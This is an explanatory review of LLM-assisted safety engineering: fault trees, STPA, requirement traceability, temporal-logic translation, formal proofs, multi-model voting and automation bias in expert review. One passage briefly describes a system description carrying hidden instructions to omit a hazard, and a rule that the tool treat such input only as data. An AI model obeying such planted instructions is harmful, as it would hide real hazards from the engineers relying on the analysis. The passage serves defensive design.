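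How well a model can review a fault tree may depend on the format in which it receives the tree. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the same trees as nested text and as a list of nodes and connections. The model did better with the nested text, which was less than half as long as the list. In a small additional test, models that received the tree as an image failed to recover the correct paths.

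### Checking a tree without a reference

Reading the cut sets is a good check even for a new plant, which may have no expert tree to compare with. Weglian advises engineers to confirm that each listed combination would cause the top event, then look for what is missing. They should look for single points of failure, symmetry where the design is symmetrical, differences where it is not, and manual actions that back up automatic ones.

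In the cooling example, the symmetry check would reveal a missing heat exchanger B, because HA would appear in the cut sets without HB, but it wouldn't reveal a missing power supply, because that omission affects both trains equally. An engineer would find it only by using knowledge of the plant to work out which single failure could stop both trains.

An LLM can help with that search without drawing the tree. Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, argue that a human analyst should lead the analysis. Their co-pilot suggests further causes for an existing tree, and they apply it to a system that keeps a car in its lane.

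This division of work limits the damage from a bad suggestion if the new cause goes under an OR gate. There it can only add ways for the system to fail, so a mistaken suggestion makes the estimated risk too high, and the analyst can delete it. Adding an event under an AND gate lowers the estimated risk, because one more thing has to go wrong before the system fails. An analyst should therefore accept it only after confirming that the extra safeguard exists and works independently of the others.

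## How can an AI-written safety requirement be traced and its meaning checked?

A fault tree shows which failures could cause an accident. Someone then has to write requirements to prevent those failures or limit the harm, and LLMs now draft these too. *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2024) describes an early pipeline that does this. It takes a short description of a car function, uses a series of prompts to have GPT-4 carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and produces safety goals, which are the top-level safety requirements.

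A safety goal leaves out technical solutions, which engineers add at lower levels. For SAFARI's malfunction, unrequested drive torque, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The motor produces drive torque that the driver did not request |
| Safety goal | The car must not accelerate without a request from the driver |
| Functional requirement | If torque exceeds the request by more than 10% of the motor's nominal torque, the drive system must remove it within 200 ms |
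| Technical requirements | A monitor must detect the excess within 100 ms, and the power electronics must cut the motor current within a further 80 ms |
| Design elements | The monitoring program and the shut-off circuit |
| Test | Inject a false torque command on a test bench and measure the time until the torque is zero |

The times are illustrative. In a real project, the 200 ms would have to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval.

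A table like this can support three claims:

- **A link exists.** Every hazard leads to at least one requirement, and every requirement to a test.
- **The link is right.** The requirement really addresses that hazard. A requirement to show a warning when the motor overheats could carry a link to the torque hazard, but it would do nothing about unrequested torque.
- **The linked requirements suffice.** If the design meets all of them, it controls the hazard.

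Software can check the first claim without interpreting the text, but the other two depend on what the requirements mean. Nouri and colleagues divided the work in the same way. They used an ordinary script to request a safety goal for every hazardous event with a severity above S0, so no such event went without one, and relied on experts to judge whether the goals were good enough.

### Links that software can enforce

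Raeisdanaei and colleagues store an STPA as objects in a Python program. Each hazard has fields for the system, the unsafe condition and the related losses. Engineers can attach safety responsibilities to the product's software in the same way. In one example, the program stops with an error if a component has no responsibilities. A script can then search for broken links after every change, which is hard to do with the Word and Excel files that many teams use.

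This only checks that the links exist. In the framework's own nuclear example, one hazard has a blank where the system's name should be. GPT-4o's brake analysis included 22 scenarios about satellites and other unrelated systems, and these also had links in the correct format.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on linking losses to hazards, using 75 pairs from five systems. The model found every link that the *STPA Handbook* gives for these pairs, with precision ranging from 50% to 100%. The perfect recall is less impressive because many of the possible pairs were true links. For military aviation, the published scores imply that the model linked all 21 pairs, 19 of which are linked in the handbook, so a program that linked every pair would have scored the same.

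For medical devices, Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a fuller record, the "source-linked safety item". It holds the model's draft statement, the source documents and their versions, the reasoning, the assumptions and any doubts. It also holds the reviewer's decision, the reason for it and any later changes. The record shows what supports a statement, while a log of prompts and runs would show how the model produced it. When a requirement changes, the tool can retrieve the hazards, safeguards and tests that depend on it.

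Experts would rate whether the sources directly support each statement, partially support it, do not support it or contradict it. That rating is more informative than the framework's traceability score, which measures only the share of items that have links. Gangopadhyay and colleagues state that the automated checks "cannot prove correctness".

### Is the link right?

*TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of whether an LLM can recognise a wrong link. It uses 2,132 pairs of requirements from a car project. In each pair, one requirement describes when the car should set or clear a fault code, and the other gives the detailed condition. The published percentages imply that 204 of the links were wrong.

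Claude 2, with no examples in its prompt, was 90.6% accurate but identified only 5 of the 204 wrong links. Accepting every link without checking any would have been 90.4% accurate.

TVR adds six similar pairs to the prompt, three with valid links and three with invalid ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised accuracy to 98.9%. TVR caught 190 wrong links but accepted 14, and it rejected 10 correct ones. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites only the accuracy, but a safety engineer would care more about the wrong links that TVR accepted.

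Niu and colleagues also compared TVR with a simpler program that measures how similar two texts are. The simpler program made 292 mistakes, none on the same pairs as TVR's 24, so the two methods disagreed on 316 pairs, which included every mistake either made. An engineer who reviewed only these pairs, about 15% of the total, could have corrected all of TVR's errors. This result is optimistic because they chose the similarity threshold that worked best on the same data. Still, disagreement between two very different methods seems a good way to choose which links to review.

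The task was also narrow, because every high-level requirement followed one of four patterns and the main question was whether the detailed condition covered the same message or signal. Judging whether a shut-off time protects a pedestrian takes more engineering knowledge than this.

Finding missing links is harder to evaluate. Human checkers confirmed 85.5% of the new links TVR proposed, but this figure measures precision and doesn't show how many links TVR missed. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) leaves out recall because no complete list of true links exists for the projects it covers. A company could estimate recall by hiding some known links and counting how many the tool restores.

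Benchmarks with a label for every pair avoid the problem. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) tested eight LLMs on four such datasets, including aerospace and healthcare requirements. Their main measure was F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, which suits safety work because missing items usually matter more than superfluous ones. Their prompts outperformed earlier methods, but the researchers still recommend using the tool to propose links for analysts to check.

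### Do the requirements suffice together?

The technical requirements in the torque example allow 100 ms for detection and 80 ms for shut-off, a total of 180 ms. If the LLM had allowed 150 ms for detection, the total would be 230 ms, which is too slow. Both requirements would still have correct links to the hazard, but a program can catch the mistake by adding up the times.

A missing requirement is much harder to catch. Suppose the monitor and the motor controller use the same current sensor. If the sensor reads too low, the controller drives too much current through the motor, but the monitor detects no excess. The car then accelerates even though the times add up. The chain also needs a requirement that the monitor use an independent measurement, and an engineer has to know how the motor works to notice that this requirement is missing.

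Nouri and colleagues had experts directly judge whether each safety goal was enough to avoid or mitigate its hazardous event. The researchers chose a function that steers around obstacles, partly because there was little public material about it for GPT-4 to have learned from. Nine experts from three companies reviewed 20 hazardous events without knowing that an LLM had written the analysis. Whether the goals were sufficient was one item on their checklist. Their 71 comments included complaints about overlapping goals and vague phrases such as "when necessary".

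Nouri and colleagues then revised the pipeline and showed it to four engineers who were working on another new function. The engineers found that some goals fully addressed the hazardous event and others did not, but the paper doesn't report how many fell into each group. The revised pipeline proposes goals that prevent the failure, avoid the situation, make the event easier to control, or reduce its severity. This gives engineers more options, but they still have to decide whether the goals they choose are enough.

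A missing component creates a gap that no check of the links can reveal. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* tests a method called EVE, which extracts a system's components from a document, validates them, and then uses a program to enumerate their combinations for STPA. The components are sensors, controllers and actuators, the parts that act on the physical system. Averaged over four models and 100 patents, the results were:

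| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 66% | 57% |
| Four searches combined | 92% | 17% |
| Four searches, then four validation votes | 81% | 74% |

The paper's discussion of its limitations gives 92% recall and 73.8% precision together, but no single set-up achieved both.

Enumeration increased the number of possible unsafe cases listed per patent from about 4 to 111. The paper counts these cases but does not assess whether they are correct. The list also loses every combination that includes a component EVE misses. If EVE had an independent 81% chance of finding each sensor, controller and actuator, it would cover only about 53% of the combinations of all three on average. Every listed case would still trace back to a component, so the traceability score would be perfect despite the missing combinations.

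### Writing the requirement as a formula

Engineers can check a requirement's meaning more rigorously if they write it in temporal logic, which describes how conditions change over time. Let *excess* mean that torque exceeds the request by more than the limit, and *off* mean that the motor produces no torque. The functional requirement becomes:

G (excess → F≤200 ms off)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤200 ms means "now or at some point in the next 200 ms". The full formula means that whenever there is excess torque, the motor must be off within 200 ms.

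An LLM could easily leave out the time limit:

G (excess → F off)

It could also reverse the condition:

G (off → F≤200 ms excess)

All three formulas contain the right terms and look similar. Comparing them on traces, which are records of how the conditions change during one run, brings out the difference:

| Trace | Requirement | Correct formula | No time limit | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
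| Excess torque, off after 150 ms, no further fault | allowed | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Excess torque, off after 5 seconds, no further fault | forbidden | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| Excess torque, never off | forbidden | rejects | rejects | **accepts** |
| Parked car, motor off, no fault | allowed | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The second trace is a counterexample to the formula without a time limit. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² during those five seconds, it gains 36 km/h, compared with less than 1.5 km/h in 200 ms. The third trace is a counterexample to the reversed formula. The motor is never off, so the "if" part is never true and the formula counts as satisfied however long the car accelerates.

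An engineer who knows the car can judge these traces without reading any formal logic. Each trace may expose only one kind of mistake, so checking a formula takes several traces.

### How often models get the formula right

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had each of six LLMs translate 15 requirements from real software projects five times. They checked all 450 resulting formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

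Only two were syntax errors, which software can detect. The most common errors were missing parts of the requirement (32) and badly defined conditions (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement, and in 18 the formula lacked an expected time operator.

The hardest requirement was to permit manual override except during two special conditions. Only 17% of first attempts were correct. Under GPT-5 mini's formula, the system would permit override at the next step if automatic control was on and neither special condition applied. The formula doesn't restrict override during the special conditions, although it sounds right. A trace that permits override during a special condition can therefore satisfy the formula but break the requirement.

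Everyday wording causes some of these errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) points to words such as "unless", which leave the timing implicit. For example, "The motor supplies torque unless there is a fault" does not specify whether the torque may return as soon as the fault clears.

Having a model write a formula several times helps, but someone then has to choose between the results. Four of the six models wrote at least one correct formula in five attempts for 93% of the requirements. Choosing the most frequent wording may not work well, because GPT-5.2 had the highest first-attempt accuracy but was the least consistent, and some of its formulas looked different but had the same meaning.

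*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses traces to choose between formulas. Two LLMs, each run at two randomness settings, write four candidate formulas. Software finds traces that some candidates accept and others reject, and an LLM judges whether each trace fits the original text. The models then revise their formulas until they roughly agree.

NeuroSTAR got 96.4% and 100% of the formulas right on two benchmarks from which Saha and colleagues had removed ambiguous items. The same models averaged 93.4% and 97.4% with ordinary prompts, so most of the performance came from the models themselves.

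The benchmarks are also much easier than real rules. Items in one benchmark averaged 9 words, and the four first drafts had the same meaning for 87% of the items. For 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words, the drafts had the same meaning for only 25%. Such disagreement can alert an engineer to a requirement that needs clearer wording.

Saha and colleagues had no correct formulas for these sections to compare against, so they used a partial check. For each of 106 final formulas, they took one of the shortest traces the formula rejected and asked people whether the law also forbade it. In 89 cases (84%), the majority said it did.

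This check would catch the reversed torque formula, which rejects a parked car with no fault. It would probably not catch the formula with no time limit, because that formula rejects only traces in which the excess torque is never removed, and the requirement forbids those too. A reviewer would need to see a trace that the formula wrongly accepts, such as one in which the torque is shut off after five seconds. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that one rejected trace is limited evidence and suggest adding accepted traces in later work.

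Comparing candidate translations also cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that software can find a difference between two translations, but that a new domain has no verified answer to show which is right. For a new safety function, someone who knows what the requirement is for has to decide.

### What a formal proof settles

Once engineers have a formula, they can use formal verification to check a design against it. The software examines every state that the modelled design can reach, and either proves that the formula always holds or produces a trace of a violation. For the torque monitor, such a trace might show that a restart at the wrong moment, which a bench test could easily miss, delays the shut-off to 260 ms.

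A proof shows whether the modelled design meets the formula, but the formula may still not capture the intent. Even the correct torque formula would allow a faulty motor to produce excess torque for 199 ms, switch off for 1 ms, and repeat this indefinitely. The motor would always be off within 200 ms, as the formula requires, but the car would keep accelerating. Engineers would have to add that the motor must stay off until a safe restart.

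The formula could also be too strict. A measurement error lasting one millisecond would force a shut-off, perhaps while the driver is overtaking, and NHTSA identified insufficient propulsion as a hazard.

A formula can hold even when the monitor does not work. If the torque reading can never rise above the limit, *excess* is never true, so the proof succeeds. Engineers call this a vacuous proof.

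*SafeGen* (Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) combines formal proofs with traceability for a motor-control chip. GPT-5 extracts 70 specifications from the design and safety documents and rates their importance from 0 to 4. It then writes assertions, which are small formulas about the chip's signals, and links each one to the specifications it supports. In a comparison limited to the signals at the edges of the chip's modules, GPT-5 wrote 976 assertions, of which 745 had valid syntax. The verification software proved 250, not counting vacuous proofs, compared with 105 and 83 for two earlier tools.

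An assertion may be unproved because it is wrong, because the design has a defect, or because the software can't determine whether the assertion holds. SafeGen uses only proved assertions in its next step, so it would discard a correct requirement that the chip fails to meet. Engineers should review unproved assertions before discarding them.

SafeGen next adds faults to the design and finds which proved assertions no longer hold. It ranks each fault by adding up the importance of the linked specifications. Tan and colleagues compared the results with a simulation of the chip and motor, in which a fault counted as critical if it changed the torque by more than 10%. For faults that leave a signal stuck at 0 or 1, the results were:

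| Method | Faults flagged | Critical faults found, of 4,889 |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the fault reaches an output | 39,240 | 4,889 |
| SafeGen | 18,869 | 3,940 |

SafeGen roughly halved the list but missed 949 critical faults, about one in five. It is therefore better suited to deciding which faults to examine first than to ruling faults out. GPT-5 also had substantial help from the documents. Tan and colleagues had based the safety document on earlier fault simulations with the same 10% limit, and it identified which parts of the chip most affected the torque.

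The links between assertions and specifications are the weakest part of the evidence, because GPT-5 made them and Tan and colleagues do not report checking them. If GPT-5 linked an assertion about torque only to a minor specification for a status signal, a dangerous fault could rank near the bottom even though the proof was sound. GPT-5's importance ratings varied little over 30 repetitions, but a model can repeat the same mistake. An engineer could check a sample of the links and ratings by hand, starting with the assertions that involve torque.

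## What checks can be built around the analysis tool?

Engineers can run the checks described so far by hand, but developers can also build checks into the tool, so that every draft goes through them before anyone relies on it. The most detailed published example is Constitutional Meta-STPA, the tool from July 2026 that filled all 156 slots when it analysed itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes its design, in which an LLM supplies the content of the analysis while ordinary code controls the structure, inspects the text and keeps the records.

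### The pipeline in order

The engineer enters a short description of the system and its control actions (the commands its controllers can give). The LLM then writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Its prompt includes a "constitution", a list of rules for the analysis, such as a ban on inventing safety standards.

Each control action next gets four slots, one for each of STPA's types of unsafe control action. The LLM must fill each slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why that type does not apply. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a safety constraint. An empty slot shows that the LLM skipped a combination, such as a brake command that stops too soon, but the slots do not catch wrong answers.

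A slot also has no setting for "unknown". When DeepSeek-V3's answers for eight slots were cut off, the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. The log records that the answers were cut off, but a slot marked not applicable gets no safety constraint. An engineer who did not check the log could mistake a technical failure for a judgement that there was no danger.

Eight small programs called validators then search the text for patterns, including vague words such as "adequate" or "timely", claims such as "certification-ready", missing confidence ratings, and standards that are not on a reference list. For the runaway motor, they would reject "Excess torque should be removed in a timely manner". They would probably accept "The monitor SHALL cut the motor current within 20 seconds of detecting excess torque" because it names a responsible component and sets a measurable limit, even though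 a car accelerating at 2 m/s² would gain 144 km/h in that time. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes the same limits in a tool that checks railway-signalling data against formal rules, where errors can go undetected if nobody has written a rule for them or if the rule is wrong.

The engineer can also have several LLMs analyse the same system. The tool pairs similar entries and shows where the analyses differ, which can expose a mistake by one of the models. An early version compared identifiers, so when two models gave a controller different names, their analyses seemed completely different. The current version drops common words such as "too" and "after", calculates the Jaccard similarity of the remaining words, and matches entries that score 0.4 or more.

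Matching entries by shared words can produce both false agreement and false disagreement. "Controller applies brakes too late after touchdown" and "Controller applies brakes too early before touchdown" share four of six distinct words, a similarity of 0.67, so the tool would count opposite errors as agreement. "Braking command delayed once aircraft lands" means much the same as the first entry but shares no words with it. The developers found that 22% of unsafe control actions matched by shared words, compared with 75% when a small language model compared their meaning. Much of the disagreement the tool shows an engineer may therefore be a difference in wording.

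An export gate then blocks the PDF and email versions while any validator error remains. The engineer can override it by giving a written reason, which the tool records. The draft stays available as plain text for the engineer to repair. The gate stops a report with known errors from going out by accident, but it would let through anything the validators miss, such as the 20-second constraint.

Finally, each run leaves a record of the tool's version, the model, its randomness setting and the seed, a number that starts its random choices. The record also holds hashes of the system description and the constitution, which are short codes that change if the files are altered. A separate log holds hashes of every prompt and response. These records can reveal unnoticed changes, such as a change in the rules between two analyses that look comparable. They can't reveal an error that was there from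 the start, because they don't show whether an analysis is correct.

The log keeps only hashes by default, to protect confidential text. A hash can confirm that nobody has altered a saved response, but it cannot recover a lost one. Rerunning the model may not reproduce the lost response either, because providers change their models and do not always use the seed. Claude Sonnet 4, whose provider ignores the seed, listed an average of 253 unsafe control actions in three runs of the same analysis, with a standard deviation of 17. A company that may have to explain an analysis years later should turn on the option to keep the full text.

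### Applying STPA to the tool itself

The developers derived the rules behind these checks by treating AI-assisted safety tools as the system under analysis. The controllers were the LLM, the validators, the comparison between models, the export gate and the engineer. Their control actions included generating hazards, flagging errors, overriding the gate and distributing the report. They then asked how each control action could be unsafe.

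Distributing the report is unsafe while validation errors remain, because someone may rely on an analysis that failed its checks. The export gate is the constraint that prevents this. Reading in a system description is unsafe if it contains hidden instructions, such as an order to leave out a hazard, so the tool must treat the description only as data.

This produced eight governance rules, which cover the logs, the run record, the gate and similar mechanisms. Another 21 rules concern how the LLM writes the analysis, such as requiring it to cover every controller and give every constraint a measurable condition. The paper presents all 29 as products of the STPA but explains the reasoning only for the eight governance rules.

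The approach works well for this kind of tool because many of the dangers can arise without any part breaking. Its weakness, as usual with STPA, is that the result depends on who is included in the control structure. The engineer is the only person listed as a controller. The analysis leaves out a manager who sets a deadline too short for a proper review, so it produced no rule about review time.

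### What the tests of the rules found

To test whether the rules follow from the tool's design, the developers had LLMs run an STPA on a description of the tool. A program then searched each analysis for keywords associated with each rule. These are the combined results for two pairs of models:

| Models | Writing rules found, of 21 | Governance rules found, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
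| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |

The developers conclude that a capable enough model can recover the rules from the design alone, but all 29 rules were in the prompt. Some of the governance rules specify which unsafe control action to list, such as exporting an analysis that failed validation as if it had passed. The stronger pair may just have been better at following instructions. That pair also recovered all eight governance rules from a different tool, a code-review assistant, but the rules were again in the prompt.

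Better evidence comes from a run with no rules. The weaker pair matched six of the eight governance rules in that run, so the hazards seem to follow at least partly from the description. Running the stronger pair without the rules would be a cleaner test.

That run belonged to an experiment on whether stricter rules lead to higher coverage, meaning more keyword matches. In an earlier trial with the models' randomness left on, coverage had risen to all eight governance rules only with the full constitution. The developers repeated the trial with a fixed seed and the randomness turned off, and the effect disappeared. They report this openly. They also had GPT-4o judge the same analyses against the definitions of the rules:

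| Rules in the prompt | Governance rules found by keywords, of 8 | Found by the LLM judge, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| General principles for a chatbot | 2 | 0 |
| The 21 writing rules | 3 | 0 |
| General principles and the 21 writing rules | 2 | 0 |
| All of these and the 8 governance rules | 3 | 0 |

Over all 29 rules, the judge and the keyword search agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. Both methods are automatic, and no safety engineer has checked either of them. The judge may be too strict or the keyword search too lenient.

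Keyword matches can show that certain words occur in an analysis, but not that the analysis is correct or that the tool obeys the rule. For example, an analysis of an emergency-braking system matched the export-gate rule because it mentioned failures reported before release. Length also affects the number of matches. When the developers expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the weaker pair's matches rose from three to all eight.

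The developers argue that the keywords at least separate AI tools from ordinary hardware, on which the weaker pair scored 0 of 8 with the full constitution. But in another set of the developers' runs, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.7 of 8 on an infusion pump, more than the weaker pair scored on the AI tool.

The evidence that the rules change how a model writes is stronger. The developers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke a particular fault, such as citing a made-up standard or sounding too confident. Each answer scored 0 if unsafe, 1 if partly safe and 2 if fully safe. The mean rose from 1.03 with no rules to 1.85 with the 21 writing rules, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. General principles about being helpful and harmless raised the mean only to 1.05. Adding the eight governance rules made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because they cover logs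 and exports.

Specific instructions help a model avoid the faults they name. But the developers wrote both the rules and the scoring scheme, and the probes did not measure how many real hazards the model found.

Full slots do not show that the control structure is complete, because the program builds the slots from whatever structure the model proposes. With identical settings, GPT-4o's analysis of the tool contained 48 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4's contained 248. At four slots per control action, that corresponds to 12 and 62 control actions. Both analyses filled every slot, so a check for empty slots would not distinguish them. The longer list is not necessarily better, since it may split one command into several.

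### Checkpoints, retrieval and stop conditions

Someone has to notice a missing controller before the program creates the slots. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a human checkpoint at that stage in the Hazard Identification Tool from Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute behind the AS-PHALT assistant. The engineer enters a short account of the system, and the LLM expands it into a description and a list of requirements. The engineer corrects these before the tool proposes any hazards. AS-PHALT has the same checkpoint. Fraunhofer IKS adds a second one after the tool proposes hazards, where engineers remove duplicates and irrelevant entries before the tool suggests risk ratings.

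At a checkpoint, an engineer can catch a false premise before later steps rely on it. For example, if the description of a robot cell leaves out the cleaner who enters at night, an engineer who knows the site can add that person, and the later steps will take them into account. Anything the engineer also overlooks will still get through.

The Hazard Identification Tool also retrieves safety documents and adds them to the prompt. It uses Hypothetical Document Embeddings, in which the LLM drafts an imaginary answer and the tool then searches for real documents that resemble it. Retrieval can correct a false statement if the right document is in the library. Omissions still get through because retrieval selects for relevance and not for coverage, as *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* points out. Searching with the LLM's draft may make this worse, since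 a draft that omits a hazard is unlikely to resemble a document about it.

Fraunhofer evaluated the tool on one limited case of collaborative manufacturing. The tool's hazard list was better and more clearly structured than one from an off-the-shelf LLM, and the experts needed less time than in a traditional workshop. The list was still less complete than one made by experts alone. That fits the institute's earlier paper, *Bridging the economic safety gap* (Beck, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025), which gave invented content and incomplete domain knowledge as reasons to keep experts involved.

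Another way to handle missing knowledge is to make the tool stop when it lacks evidence. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes this for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. In the paper's example, reactor operators must recognise from their instruments that a steam generator tube has ruptured, then choose the right response.

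Each step of the analysis has a "contract" that specifies the inputs it needs, the sources the LLM may use, the form of the output, the conditions for stopping and the reviewer's decision. For example, the LLM may use general guidance on the method to define a factor that affects performance, but not as evidence of how a particular plant staffs its control room. If the relevant procedure is missing, the LLM must stop and ask for it. Every claim also has a status, such as "unsupported" or "analyst judgement required". Such a status would have described DeepSeek-V3's eight cut-off answers much more accurately than "not applicable".

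Contracts catch unsupported claims and steps taken out of order. They miss weak evidence, because a program can check that the evidence field is filled in but not that the evidence is good enough. Hildebrandt warns that a form full of weak evidence can create false confidence. The proposal has not yet been evaluated, but it includes a test that any company could run on its own tool. The company leaves out a document that the analysis needs and checks whether the tool reports the gap or fills it with general statements.

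### Why votes between models add little

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of the hazards in a system. In the first case, their misses are independent. In the second, half of each model's misses are hazards that all three miss, and the rest are independent.

| Method | Hazards missed, independent models | Hazards missed, shared blind spot |
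|---|---|---|
| One model | 20% | 20% |
| Keep hazards that at least two models list | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Keep every hazard that any model lists | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Adding more models would bring the middle column close to zero if the engineer kept every hazard that any model listed. Adding models with the same blind spot can never bring the right-hand column below 10%. Majority voting on hazard lists discards real hazards that only one model found.

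Measurements suggest that real models are closer to the right-hand column. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not necessarily make voting more useful.

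Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. People disagree on many of the sentences used, so the exact figures may not carry over to engineering. Still, unanimous agreement among models is clearly weaker evidence than it appears.

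Running one model several times has a similar limit. In the study of 100 patents, four searches raised recall from 66% to 92%, but recall would have reached nearly 99% if the searches' misses had been independent. Most of the gain came from the second search.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to safety work. Three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and extracted the hazard statements, such as warnings of flammability. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of statements.

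| Set-up | Failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote of the three | 1 of 90 |

The vote protected against errors by the two weaker models but did not beat the best one. It failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models omitted a statement, which left no majority for that statement. The voting program can therefore cause failures of its own. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the program failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. The evidence is thin, with only nine chemicals, but comparing a vote with its best member rather than its average member is good practice for any tool.

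Giving the models different jobs may help more than giving them all the same one. Hildebrandt suggests that one model write the analysis, another check its evidence and a third check its numbers, though blind spots can remain if the same model fills all three roles. Using a different kind of check alongside an LLM is safer still. In the car project, a simple text-similarity program and an LLM checked the same requirement links and made no mistakes in common.

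A company can measure how many hazards all its candidate models miss before it pays for more models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that no method of choosing between models' answers can be right more often than the share of questions that at least one model gets right. All 67 models in that study failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have reached only 94.8%. The average correlation between pairs of models had suggested a shared failure rate of only about 2%, so the company needs to count the shared failures directly. It could run the models on an old project with, say, 60 known hazards. If they all miss the same 6, their merged lists cannot include more than 90% of the known hazards, and the 6 misses show where the company needs a specialist or another kind of check.

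## Does expert review catch what the AI misses?

Most proposals for AI-assisted safety analysis rely on a human expert to catch the remaining mistakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues, for example, have a person guide GPT-4o with examples and then check its output for correctness and usefulness. Both criteria apply only to what the AI produced, so an expert could confirm that all 50 listed unsafe control actions are correct and useful without noticing that a 51st is missing.

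### Checking a list and searching beyond it

Suppose a machine has 20 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 17 of them, and an AI draft lists 13. An engineer reviewing the draft has to check those 13 entries and also find the seven missing hazards. Checking is a limited task, because the engineer can see what to look up and when every entry has been covered. The search for missing hazards has no clear end, and nothing in the draft points to them. The engineer can therefore check every entry properly and still be no closer to finding the other seven.

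Better tools mostly speed up checking the hazards the AI has listed. According to *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, structured output is faster to validate than long narrative answers. But it doesn't help reviewers think of hazards the AI missed, such as a cleaner entering the robot cell at night.

Constitutional Meta-STPA, the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, also prompts the engineer to look for omissions. After each major section, the LLM must ask the engineer whether there are items to add and name areas where it may have missed hazards. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the engineer has already read the draft by then, and the areas come from the same model that overlooked the hazards.

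Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as a QM rating for a dangerous event, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the aid did not flag, such as an unlisted hazard.

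Errors of commission are easier to measure than errors of omission. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the usual method, which is to count how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice from medical software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. To measure errors of omission in a hazard analysis, an evaluator needs to know about hazards that the tool missed.

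The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. Adding a missing hazard takes more work than approving a listed one, because the engineer has to write the row, rate it and link it.

Experienced engineers may be less susceptible to automation bias than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence or none.

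### The competence shadow

Siddique turned these ideas into a mathematical model in March 2026. The "competence shadow" is the way an engineer's thinking narrows after they read an AI's analysis. An AI analysing a care robot might organise the hazards around mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list may never consider how a person with dementia could react to the robot.

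The model has four mechanisms, and each leaves the reviewer with only a fraction of the ability to find hazards the AI missed:

| Mechanism | What happens | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Hazards outside the draft's categories become harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | Checking the draft takes 70% of the effort | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Engineers drop some real hazards because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
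| Time compression | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule by 40% | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four fractions, which gives about 0.10. For a single reviewer who starts from the AI's draft, the formula is:

share of hazards found = A + (1 − A) × r × H

A is the share of hazards the AI finds, H is the share the engineer would find alone, and r is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains during review. With A = 0.65, H = 0.85 and r = 0.10, together they find 0.68 of the hazards. On the machine with 20 hazards, the AI lists 13 and the reviewer adds an average of 0.6, while the same engineer working alone would have found 17.

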